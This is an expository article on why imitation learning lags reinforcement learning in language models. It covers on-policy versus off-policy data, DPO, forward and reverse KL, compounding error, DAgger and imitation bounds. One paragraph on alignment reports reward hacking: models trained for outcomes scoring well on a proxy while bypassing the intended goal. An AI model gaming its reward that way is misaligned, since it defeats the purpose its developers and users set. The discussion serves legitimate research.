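# On-policy and off-policy training data as an explanation of why imitation falls short of reinforcement learning

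## Imitation, reinforcement learning and who writes the training text

Language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Developers first train a model to predict a very large body of existing text. They then train it further for particular work, such as answering questions or operating software, mainly through imitation or reinforcement learning. In imitation, the model learns to reproduce good examples that someone else has written. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Models that imitate a fixed set of demonstrations often end up less capable than models that went through reinforcement learning, and this difference in task performance is called the capability gap. One explanation for the gap is that a model trained by reinforcement learning learns from text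 it wrote itself, while an imitating model learns from text written by someone else.

A small arithmetic problem from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is enough to explain the methods: what is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20? The primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, and they add up to 77. Suppose a model gets this right on some attempts, but on others it includes 9 in the list, adds correctly and gets 86.

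### Policies, prefixes and four ways to train

When the model has written "2, 3, 5, 7," it assigns a probability to every token that could come next and draws one. Everything it has to go on at that moment, the question plus the text so far, is the prefix, or state. The policy is the rule that turns a prefix into probabilities for the next choice. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these choices:

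$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this formula in reinforcement learning terms, with the prefix as the state and the next token as the action. Each token the model chooses becomes part of the next prefix, so once it has written the 9, every later prefix contains that 9.

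Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from a worked solution that ends in 77. Training raises the probability of each token in that solution, given the solution's earlier tokens. When the targets are demonstrations by an expert, either a person or a stronger model, researchers also call this behavior cloning. Because the learner generates nothing during training, it practices continuing "2, 3, 5, 7," with 11 but never practices continuing a list that mistakenly includes 9. This makes compounding error possible, where early mistakes lead to prefixes absent from training and the total loss grows faster than the length of the task.

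Reinforcement learning from a checked answer needs only the final number, 77, and not a worked solution. The model writes several attempts, a program extracts the final number from each, and an attempt earns a reward of 1 if the number is right and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more probable, and the cycle repeats with the updated model. Lambert points out that a problem the model always solves or never solves gives no gradient, because all the attempts earn the same reward. The method therefore depends on coverage, which is the probability that the source of the data gives to the responses the learner needs to see. If the model never reaches 77, training has no correct attempt to reinforce, but an outside demonstrator can still show the model the solution.

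Many tasks have no correct answer to check against, so developers collect comparisons between responses instead. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI set the pattern in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on demonstrations by hired labelers, had labelers rank model outputs, and trained a reward model to predict those rankings. The language model then wrote new responses, and reinforcement learning trained it to raise the scores that the reward model gave them. Reward models usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ for a prompt $x$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Under this assumption, people prefer a response that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. The scores are reliable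 only for text similar to what the reward model was trained on, so the objective usually includes a penalty, weighted by a coefficient $\beta$, for drifting away from the starting model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution of the penalized problem: the best policy $\pi^*$ is the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the total is one. Turned around, this gives the reward in terms of the policy:

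$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. What remains is a loss that needs nothing but pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. Let $s(y)$ be the policy's implied reward for a response: $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the current policy gives it and the probability that the starting policy gave it. The loss on one pair is then

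$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

For the primes, a pair might be a correct solution ending in 77 and an incorrect attempt ending in 86. The update makes the solution more likely relative to the attempt, most strongly when the policy's implied rewards rank the incorrect attempt higher.

### On-policy and off-policy

On-policy data are text or actions sampled from the current version of the model being trained. Off-policy data come from any other source, such as a human, another model, or an older version of the same model. The terms come from the wider field of reinforcement learning. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes the target policy, which is being learned, from the behavior policy, whose actions produce the data. Learning is on-policy when the two are the same.

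Lambert notes that work on preferences often uses "on-policy" more loosely, to include text from the checkpoint that existed before preference training began. The strict sense is the useful one for explaining the capability gap, because the explanation depends on whether the learner trains on the prefixes it currently produces. In the standard DPO recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, the starting model writes the pairs, so the data are on-policy in the loose sense, but after the first update they are no longer on-policy in the strict sense. Because generating and labeling new pairs costs money, practitioners often reuse public datasets written by other models.

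The terms "online" and "offline" are sometimes confused with "on-policy" and "off-policy". Offline preference training uses a fixed set of responses, while online preference training gathers comparisons of responses that the model produces as it trains. In the version of online DPO that *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes, the current model writes two responses, a second language model picks the better one, and the current model is then trained on that preference with the DPO loss. Strictly, "online" refers to when the data arrive and "on-policy" to who wrote them. Online data are usually on-policy, but not always entirely. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) observes that many online methods collect data in batches between updates, and some mix in off-policy responses.

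### Two separate questions

Training methods thus differ in who writes the text and in what signal training attaches to it. Zhao and colleagues call the first "trajectory provenance" and the second the "supervision interface". *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, makes the same division in a table that classifies methods by sampling and reward signal.

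The failed attempt at the primes illustrates the second question. A final reward of 0 shows that the attempt is wrong but not where the mistake is. A comparison with a correct solution also shows that another response was better. Per-token scores from a teacher model can identify the 9 as the mistake. Target tokens give the token that should appear at each position, but in ordinary SFT those are positions in the demonstrator's solution, and the failed attempt isn't used.

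| Method | Who writes the training text | Signal attached to it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A demonstrator (off-policy) | Target tokens |
| Filtered self-training | The model itself, in batches (on-policy when sampled) | Target tokens, after a check or a reward model has removed the poor attempts |
| Offline DPO | Whoever wrote the fixed set (off-policy) | A comparison of two responses |
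| Online DPO | The current model (on-policy) | A comparison of two responses |
| On-policy distillation | The current model (on-policy) | A teacher's score for every token |
| Outcome reinforcement learning | The current model (on-policy) | One reward per attempt, from a checker or a reward model |

Some methods don't fit neatly into the table's cells. Filtered self-training, which Lambert describes under the name rejection sampling, uses the same loss as SFT, but the texts the model imitates are first selected using a reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, raising the log-probability of correct samples from the current model is the simplest form of reinforcement learning. (Most practical algorithms also compare each attempt with the average, and so lower the probability of wrong answers.) Reward models also complicate the first column. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs mostly on outputs of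 the earlier, supervised models, then used it to score on-policy text, so the scores came from a model trained largely on off-policy text.

### Forward and reverse KL

Much of the literature states the difference between imitation and reinforcement learning through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and the average has to run over samples from one side or the other. For a teacher $P$ and a student $Q$:

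$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \sum_y Q(y)\log\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}$$

Forward KL averages over the teacher's samples, reverse KL over the student's. Take the prefix "2, 3, 5, 7," and pretend that only 11 or 9 can follow. The teacher gives 11 a probability of 0.99 and 9 a probability of 0.01. The student gives each 0.5. Then, with natural logarithms:

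$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = 0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.5} + 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.5} \approx 0.64$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.61$$

The reverse KL is larger because half of the student's samples contain a token that the teacher hardly ever writes. As the teacher's probability for 9 approaches zero, the reverse KL grows without limit, while the forward KL never exceeds about 0.69.

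Now suppose there are two good ways to do the addition: in order, or by pairing numbers that make 20, such as 3 and 17. The teacher uses each half the time, and the student uses the first 99 times in 100. Forward KL is now 1.61 and reverse KL is 0.64, swapping the earlier values. Forward KL heavily penalizes a student for leaving out something the teacher does, while reverse KL heavily penalizes it for doing something the teacher would not. This is why forward KL is called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", as in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026). The two-outcome case also extends to larger sets of responses. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves that sorting all possible responses into two groups yields a lower bound on the forward KL, so the penalty grows without limit as a student drops any group present in the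 data.

Over a whole response, KL is a sum of such terms, one for each token, at prefixes that come from whoever supplies the samples. Forward KL therefore compares teacher and student at prefixes the teacher wrote. Reverse KL compares them at the student's prefixes, the ones with a stray 9 included. (A trainer can also mix the two, applying the forward formula token by token to text the student wrote, so the direction of the KL is not a perfect guide to authorship.)

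SFT minimizes the forward KL from the demonstrator to the model, because its average loss equals that KL plus a term that depends only on the demonstrator, which training cannot change. Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty draws its samples from the model rather than the demonstrator. It minimizes a reverse KL, as Lambert derives, but toward a different target, the reweighted starting policy from the derivation of DPO. For example, if the starting model reaches the correct answer, 77, half the time, a correct answer earns 1 and any other earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.2, then the target policy reaches 77 with probability $e^5/(e^5+1)$, or about 99.3%.

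### What a comparison of the two methods leaves open

SFT on demonstrations and outcome reinforcement learning, the first and last rows of the table, differ in both columns. If the model trained with reinforcement learning solves more problems, the reason may be that it practiced on its own prefixes or that a reward for correct answers is a better training signal than tokens to copy. Comparing the two methods cannot show which difference matters.

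Pairs of methods that differ in only one column of the table are more informative. Offline and online DPO use the same loss and the same kind of signal but differ in who writes the responses. On-policy distillation and outcome reinforcement learning both train on the student's own responses but differ in the signal. Even these comparisons need care, because new responses need new labels, which may come from a different judge than the labels in the fixed set. A poor demonstrator, or one that solves problems in a way the student's network cannot represent, could also produce a gap, and the table leaves out both possibilities.

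Whether reinforcement learning's advantage comes from on-policy data or from the reward matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Training for outcomes reinforces whatever earns the reward, including methods that nobody anticipated or wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats this as a systemic risk in current models, which can score highly on a proxy while bypassing the goal behind it. The common countermeasure is a KL penalty, which keeps a model near a trusted starting policy, but *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* argues on theoretical grounds that the penalty becomes unreliable for advanced agents when the starting policy is only a predictive model of trusted behavior. Imitation has no outcome reward to exploit, because it trains the model toward what a demonstrator would do. If the advantage comes mostly from on-policy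 data, an imitator corrected on its own outputs might catch up without anyone optimizing it for outcomes. That approach is ruled out, or at least much less promising, if the advantage comes from the reward. Even if it works, a teacher that acquired its skill through outcome training may pass on the habits that came with it.

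## Why an imitator's errors can grow with the length of the task

The idea that imitators suffer from learning on someone else's data comes from robotics. When a program trained to copy a human driver takes over the driving, its own steering determines what the camera shows next. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that supervised learning normally assumes training and test inputs come from the same distribution, and that imitation breaks this assumption. They proved that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the number of steps.

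### The quadratic bound

An expert performs a task of $H$ steps, each worth at most 1. The expert is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. In the states the expert visits, a learner that has cloned it picks a different action with an average probability of $\varepsilon$ per step.

Until its first mistake, the learner does exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in states the expert visits and the error rate $\varepsilon$ still applies. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the $H$ steps is therefore at most $H\varepsilon$. After a mistake, the learner may face states that appear in no demonstration, and nothing limits its error rate there. In the worst case it loses everything that remains, which is at most $H$. Let $J$ stand for the expected total reward, $\pi^*$ for the expert and $\hat\pi$ for the learner. Then

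$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le H\varepsilon \cdot H = H^2\varepsilon$$

Suppose the task has 100 steps and the error rate is 0.001. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, calculate the worst case by adding up the losses over every possible time of the first mistake. The first mistake falls on step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and ruins that step and all later ones, so the expected loss is

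$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} (H-t+1)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1} \approx 4.9 \text{ steps}$$

About 90% of attempts contain no mistake at all, and the others lose about half the task on average. If each mistake costs only its own step, the expected loss is $H\varepsilon$, or 0.1 steps. The same error rate can thus produce losses that differ by a factor of almost 50. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the larger loss from 4.9 to 18.8, nearly four times as much, while the smaller one only doubles. (The quadratic growth eventually stops, because the learner can't lose more than all $H$ steps.)

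Sequence prediction can produce the same growth. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, with error rate $\varepsilon$. At test time the model has to rely on its own previous item, and the expected number of wrong items becomes

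$$\frac{H}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{H+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

With the same 100 steps and error rate of 0.001, the formula gives 4.7. It fits a model that tracks whether a running count is odd or even. After one slip, every later entry is wrong until another slip cancels it, even though each entry in between follows correctly from the one before. The stray 9 in the list of primes has a similar effect.

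In the running count, the harm is in the record itself. A driver who drifts toward the edge of the road, by contrast, has done little harm yet, and a competent driver would steer back. A model trained to imitate an expert driver may not, because the expert never drifted and so never demonstrated the correction. More training on states where the car has drifted could fix that failure.

### DAgger

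Ross, Gordon and Bagnell designed an algorithm for this purpose, DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. Collect demonstrations from the expert and train a policy on them, as in ordinary cloning.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add these states and answers to all the earlier data, retrain on the whole collection, and go back to step 2.

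After the last round, the trainer keeps the policy that performs best in validation. Optionally, the expert chooses some of the actions in early rounds, when a poor policy might otherwise visit mostly useless states.

DAgger trains the learner on states that the learner itself reaches, but the learner still copies target actions and never sees a reward. This makes the method a direct test of the idea that imitators need on-policy data. The data are only partly on-policy in the strict sense, because the growing dataset includes states that earlier versions of the learner reached.

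Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and on handwriting. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a linear controller learned to steer from small images of the track and a human's demonstrations. Cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were nearly alike and contained few recoveries. After 15 rounds, the DAgger policy never fell off the track, while a policy from an earlier interactive method still fell about twice per lap. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed the player pressed against one. The cloned player often ended up in that position and stayed there. DAgger's players learned to get out, because they reached the same position during training and were given the expert's action for it.

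The gain in handwriting recognition was smaller. The model read words letter by letter, using its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. Training with correct previous letters gave 83.6% accuracy per character, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. The words averaged about eight letters, and the previous guess was only a small part of the input, so errors could not compound much.

### The no-regret argument

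The guarantee for DAgger comes from online learning, the theory of decisions made in rounds. In round $i$, an algorithm picks a policy $\pi_i$ and then receives a loss function $\ell_i$. Its regret is the average loss of its picks minus the average loss of the single best policy over all the rounds. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows.

Ross and colleagues define $\ell_i(\pi)$ as the loss of policy $\pi$, compared with the expert, on the states that $\pi_i$ visits. Retraining on all the data so far amounts to picking the policy with the lowest total loss over past rounds. This strategy, Follow-the-Leader, has no regret if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. After $N$ rounds,

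$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\pi_i) \le \varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight, and $\gamma_N$ is the regret. Each term $\ell_i(\pi_i)$ on the left is a policy's loss on the states it reaches itself. If the average of these terms is small, at least one of the policies must have a small loss on its own states. Apart from logarithmic factors, about $H$ rounds are enough to reduce the regret to order $1/H$.

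The argument does not show that $\varepsilon_N$ is small. If no policy in the student's class can match the expert on all the states that the successive learners reached, $\varepsilon_N$ stays large and the guarantee is weak.

### Recoverability

A low error rate on the learner's own states limits the total loss only if single mistakes are cheap. The recoverability constant $\mu$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Let $Q_h(x,a)$ be the expected reward from taking action $a$ in state $x$ at step $h$ and letting the expert do the rest. Then

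$$\mu = \max_{x,a,h}\big(Q_h(x,\pi^*(x)) - Q_h(x,a)\big)$$

To get from $\mu$ to a bound on the total loss, imagine a series of hybrid attempts in which the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert finishes. With $t = 0$ the expert does everything, and with $t = H$ the learner does. Raising $t$ by one hands a single extra step to the learner. This changes the result only if the learner disagrees with the expert at that step, and then it costs at most $\mu$, because the expert handles everything that follows. Adding up the $H$ changes gives

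$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \mu H \varepsilon$$

In the example with 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound is 0.1 when $\mu$ is 1, 0.5 when $\mu$ is 5, and 10 when $\mu$ is 100. The last value equals the quadratic bound. DAgger's guarantee is therefore no better than cloning's when the reward lost to one wrong action can grow in proportion to $H$. Super Tux Kart puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, which keeps the loss from one bad turn small. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) warn in *How to Guide Your Learner* that recoverability often fails where single errors are dangerous.

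The symbol $\varepsilon$ also means different things in the two bounds. In $H^2\varepsilon$, it is the error rate on the expert's states, which a trainer can reduce by fitting demonstrations, while in $\mu H\varepsilon$ it is the error rate on the learner's own states. Neither bound shows how much data it takes to make $\varepsilon$ small, so we can't tell from them which method learns more from the same number of demonstrations.

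### When querying the expert does not help

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues studied how well any algorithm can do with expert data from $n$ attempts. They used small tabular problems with $S$ states, where the learner has to find out the right action for each state separately. Cloning a deterministic expert loses at most on the order of $SH^2/n$. They also proved that for any learner there is a problem on which it loses at least that much, up to a constant, even if it can query the expert during its own $n$ attempts. DAgger therefore cannot improve on cloning in the worst case.

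Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) explain the square in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*. At every step, the learner has a chance of about $S/n$ of meeting a state where it has never observed the correct action and has to guess. The chance that it has already gone wrong by step $t$ is about $St/n$. If a wrong guess leads to a dead end with no further reward, the expected loss is the sum of these chances over all $H$ steps, which is of order $SH^2/n$. The expert's advice doesn't help there because the expert couldn't get out of the dead end either, so $\mu$ is of order $H$.

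This result is stronger than the original worst case of Ross and Bagnell, who constructed a task on which a learner with error rate $\varepsilon$ loses on the order of $H^2\varepsilon$. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues noticed that a learner that clones the expert on that task needs only one demonstration to reach zero loss. Ross and Bagnell's example shows how much damage a given error rate can do, but not that cloning would produce that error rate.

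Interaction does help in tabular problems where the expert can recover from mistakes. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues proved in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* that a learner with access to the expert can reach a loss of order $\mu SH/n$ in these problems. Learners with fixed demonstrations can do no better than order $SH^2/n$ in the worst case, even when $\mu$ is only 1. For a task of 100 steps with $\mu = 5$, the two rates differ by a factor of 20. This result is the clearest theoretical support for the claim that an imitator falls short because it never trains on the states its own actions lead to.

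Even without new labels, a learner can also do better if it knows exactly which state follows each action. The best achievable rate for fixed demonstrations then improves from $H^2$ to $H^{3/2}$, according to *Provably Breaking*. A language model generating plain text has this knowledge, because the next prefix is the old prefix plus the chosen token. But a bound that counts states is of little use for text, because almost every long prefix is new and what matters is how well the policy generalizes to it.

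### Cloning with log loss

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, allow for such generalization. Their learner chooses from a class of policies $\Pi$, which can be anything from a table to a neural network. They assume the expert is realizable, meaning its exact policy is in the class. The number of policies, $|\Pi|$, replaces the number of states. The total reward for an attempt lies between 0 and $R$, where $R = H$ if each step can earn 1, and $R = 1$ if only the final answer is marked.

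The main idea is to count mistakes per attempt instead of per step. Assume for now that every policy in the class is deterministic. Take a candidate policy that has a probability $p$ of disagreeing with the expert somewhere in the task. Each demonstration reveals a disagreement with probability $p$, so the candidate survives $n$ independent demonstrations with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. The chance that any candidate this bad survives is then at most $|\Pi|e^{-pn}$. Setting this equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $p$ gives

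$$p = \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

When the surviving policy acts alone, it departs from the expert with the same probability $p$, because the two behave identically until they first disagree. Even if every departure loses the entire reward, the expected loss is at most $Rp$, which does not include the length of the task. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations, a failure probability of 5% and a reward of 1 for the final answer, the learner loses at most 0.017, whether the task has 10 steps or 10,000.

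The argument in this form requires a policy that fits the demonstrations perfectly. If the fit leaves some errors per step, the factor of $H$ can return. Log loss, which supervised fine-tuning of language models minimizes, is less prone to this problem. It is the sum of $-\log \pi(a_h \mid x_h)$ over the expert's actions, which equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the whole sequence of actions. Training token by token with log loss therefore also fits whole responses.

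Foster and colleagues measure the quality of this fit with the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's distribution over whole attempts, $P$, and the learner's, $Q$:

$$D_H^2(P,Q) = \sum_{\tau}\left(\sqrt{P(\tau)} - \sqrt{Q(\tau)}\right)^2$$

The sum runs over all possible attempts $\tau$. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they do not overlap. Suppose the expert always writes the same response to a given prompt, and the learner writes that response with probability $1-p$. The formula simplifies to $2 - 2\sqrt{1-p}$, which is close to $p$ when $p$ is small. If the learner has an independent 0.001 chance of error at each of 100 steps, $p$ is 0.095 and the squared Hellinger distance is 0.098. For a deterministic expert, the distance is therefore roughly the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the attempt. Unlike forward KL, it stays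 finite when the learner gives zero probability to something the expert does.

Standard results on maximum likelihood show that log-loss cloning brings this distance down to at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. Foster and colleagues prove that the loss in reward is at most $4R$ times the distance when the expert is deterministic. Together, with a small adjustment for the failure probability, these give

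$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

If every step can earn a reward, so that $R = H$, this bound grows linearly with the length of the task, a rate that researchers had previously thought required interaction. Foster and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, using a problem with two states, two actions, two possible policies and $\mu = 1$. Every algorithm loses at least on the order of $H/n$ on this problem, even if it can query the expert. Interaction therefore has no general advantage without further assumptions about the class of policies.

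### Why the quadratic bound still holds

This result is consistent with the bound of Ross and Bagnell, which remains correct for a given error rate $\varepsilon$. The older analysis became too pessimistic when it combined that bound with an estimate of $\varepsilon$ from the amount of data. It allowed an error rate of about $\log|\Pi|/n$ per step and multiplied it by $RH$. The error rate and the multiplier can each be exact on some problem, but not both on the same problem.

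Suppose a learner has an average error rate of 0.001 per step on a 100-step task. If the errors are spread evenly, almost one attempt in ten contains a mistake, and the expected loss is 4.9 steps when a mistake ruins that step and every later one. If the errors are instead concentrated in one attempt in a thousand, which is wrong at every step, the expected loss is 0.1 steps. Large losses require spread-out errors, but a learner with spread-out errors gets a step wrong in many demonstrations, so training on whole demonstrations quickly rules out its policy. Concentrated errors are hard to detect because they appear in so few demonstrations, but for the same reason they add little to the expected loss.

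A long task can still be harder to imitate, because the size of the policy class may depend on the number of steps. The table gives the rates for cloning a deterministic expert, leaving out constants and the failure probability. $\Pi_1$ is the class of possible policies for a single step.

| | One mark at the end ($R=1$) | Up to 1 per step ($R=H$) |
|---|---|---|
| Same parameters at every step | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $H\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ |
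| Separate parameters for each step | $H\log\lvert\Pi_1\rvert/n$ | $H^2\log\lvert\Pi_1\rvert/n$ |

A policy with separate parameters for each step consists of $H$ policies, so $\log|\Pi|$ is $H$ times as large as $\log|\Pi_1|$. With 10 states and two actions, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 7 for a single table used at every step and about 693 for a different table at each of 100 steps. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues found the quadratic rate in the bottom right corner because their learners used a different table at each step. DAgger helps such learners by replacing $R$ in the bound with $\mu$. Language models use the same parameters at every position, so they belong in the top row.

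Even in the top row, $\log|\Pi|$ can grow with the length of the task. Foster and colleagues trained imitators on tasks of different lengths. They gave each imitator the same network architecture as the expert, so that the expert was realizable. For a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, they varied the length from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards to remove the effect of $R$. The loss did not rise with length, and in Beamrider it fell slightly.

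In their language task, by contrast, the imitator's loss grew with the length of the sequence when the number of demonstrations was held fixed. The task required a small transformer to close three kinds of brackets in the correct order. A rough measure of the complexity of the expert's network, based on the size of its weights, also grew with length. Foster and colleagues therefore attribute the extra loss to the harder task, not to compounding error. This explanation is plausible, but the measure is only a proxy for $\log|\Pi|$. Whatever the cause, the imitator still did worse on longer problems.

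Human writers are not deterministic, and an expert that varies its choices is harder to clone. The main term of the bound then becomes of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

so halving the loss takes about four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. Here $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expected reward varies with the expert's random choices. If a writer alternates between two equally good phrasings, this contributes nothing to $\sigma^2$. If some of the writer's choices are better than others, it does. With a single final mark the bound still has no explicit dependence on length, but if every step can earn a reward, the number of demonstrations required can again grow with $H^2$. Querying the expert offers no general escape here either, because the lower bound for stochastic experts also covers interactive algorithms.

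### Continuous actions

Errors can grow even faster for robots that choose continuous quantities, such as a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the growth can be exponential in the number of steps. For example, a deviation that grows by 10% per step is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. Exponential growth can happen even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the physical system is stable, meaning that disturbances fade on their own. The result covers every method that learns only from the expert's data and produces a smooth policy with simple randomness.

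The favorable results for discrete actions don't apply to continuous ones, because they depend on matching the expert exactly most of the time. A language model can choose the same token as the expert, but a learned controller almost never outputs exactly the same angle. The squared Hellinger distance between two deterministic controllers can therefore be at its maximum even when their outputs are nearly identical.

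Not all known remedies require on-policy data. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding random noise to the expert's actions while recording some of the demonstrations can be enough. The noise pushes the system slightly off course and the recording captures the expert's corrections, so the learner gets the examples of recovery it needs without having to make the errors itself. In a simulated running task, this did about as well as more elaborate methods that repeatedly query the expert.

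### The puzzle

Cloning seems well suited to language models, which choose discrete tokens, use the same parameters at every position and train with log loss. If a model can also represent the expert, the theorems of Foster and colleagues imply that there is no general reason to ask the expert about the model's own attempts.

There are exceptions even under these assumptions. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first choice is very complicated but any poor first choice is easy to correct. A cloner has to learn the complicated choice, while DAgger can learn the correction instead. They call the example "somewhat contrived", and DAgger's advantage in it does not depend on the length of the task.

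The comparison also depends on whether attempts or labels are counted. The lower bounds count whole attempts, and an interactive learner receives an expert label at every step of each attempt. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) counts individual labels instead. Its algorithm runs the current policy, picks one state from the run, asks a deterministic expert about that state alone, and updates the policy. After $N$ labels, its loss is of order $\mu H\log|\Pi|/N$. The same number of labels makes up only $N/H$ full demonstrations, for which the cloning bound is of order $RH\log|\Pi|/N$. Interaction therefore has the better guarantee if an interactive label costs less than about $R/\mu$ times as much as a demonstration label. On several of four simulated robot tasks, each 1,000 steps long, the algorithm matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. The gains were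 smaller on the easier tasks.

In practice, interaction often helps more than these exceptions suggest. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) observes that DAgger and on-policy distillation significantly outperform cloning in a wide range of settings. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that the loss from cloning grew strongly with the length of the task, while the loss from DAgger grew less. The theory that favors cloning assumes that the student can represent the expert and that the expert's demonstrations are free of noise. Recent attempts to explain the gap between theory and practice drop one of these assumptions.

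## When asking the expert about the learner's own outputs helps

Foster and colleagues favor cloning when the learner can represent the expert and the demonstrations are clean, but these conditions often fail in practice. A small model usually cannot represent a large one, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the large model's behavior exactly. Demonstrations are rarely clean, because people make mistakes and language models choose their words partly at random. Theories that drop one condition or the other differ on when asking the expert about the learner's own outputs helps.

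### Fitting an expert the student cannot represent

In a misspecified setting, the most a trainer can hope for is a student nearly as close to the expert as the closest policy in its class. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measured closeness by the squared Hellinger distance between whole responses. They looked for the smallest factor $C_{\text{apx}}$ such that the trained student $\hat\pi$ satisfies

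$$D_H^2(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^*}) \le C_{\text{apx}}\,\min_{\pi\in\Pi} D_H^2(P^{\pi},P^{\pi^*}) + \varepsilon_n$$

where $P^\pi$ is the distribution of responses under policy $\pi$, $\pi^*$ is the expert, and $\varepsilon_n$ shrinks to zero as the number of demonstrations grows.

For log loss, the factor is at least of order $H$. If the closest policy lies at a squared distance of 0.0001 from the expert and responses are 1,000 tokens long, log-loss training can produce a policy at a distance of order 0.1, however many demonstrations it uses. The factor can also be infinite. Suppose a candidate matches the expert except that it gives zero probability to a phrase the expert uses in one response out of 1,000. Its log loss becomes infinite as soon as that phrase appears in the data, so training rejects it, even if every other candidate is much worse.

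Interaction does not remove the factor of $H$. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every objective that sums a separate loss for each token incurs this factor, including the objectives of online imitation algorithms. A more elaborate estimator achieves a constant factor from fixed demonstrations alone, so the demonstrations contain enough information, but it requires solving a min-max problem that is impractical for large models. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant factor, even for simple linear models.

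The choice of distance matters too. Xu, Yuan and Zhan, in *Autoregressive Learning under Joint KL Analysis*, use the KL divergence between whole responses instead and find a factor that does not depend on $H$. Response length then affects the error from limited data, which can grow with $H^2$ for any learner that has to return a policy from the class.

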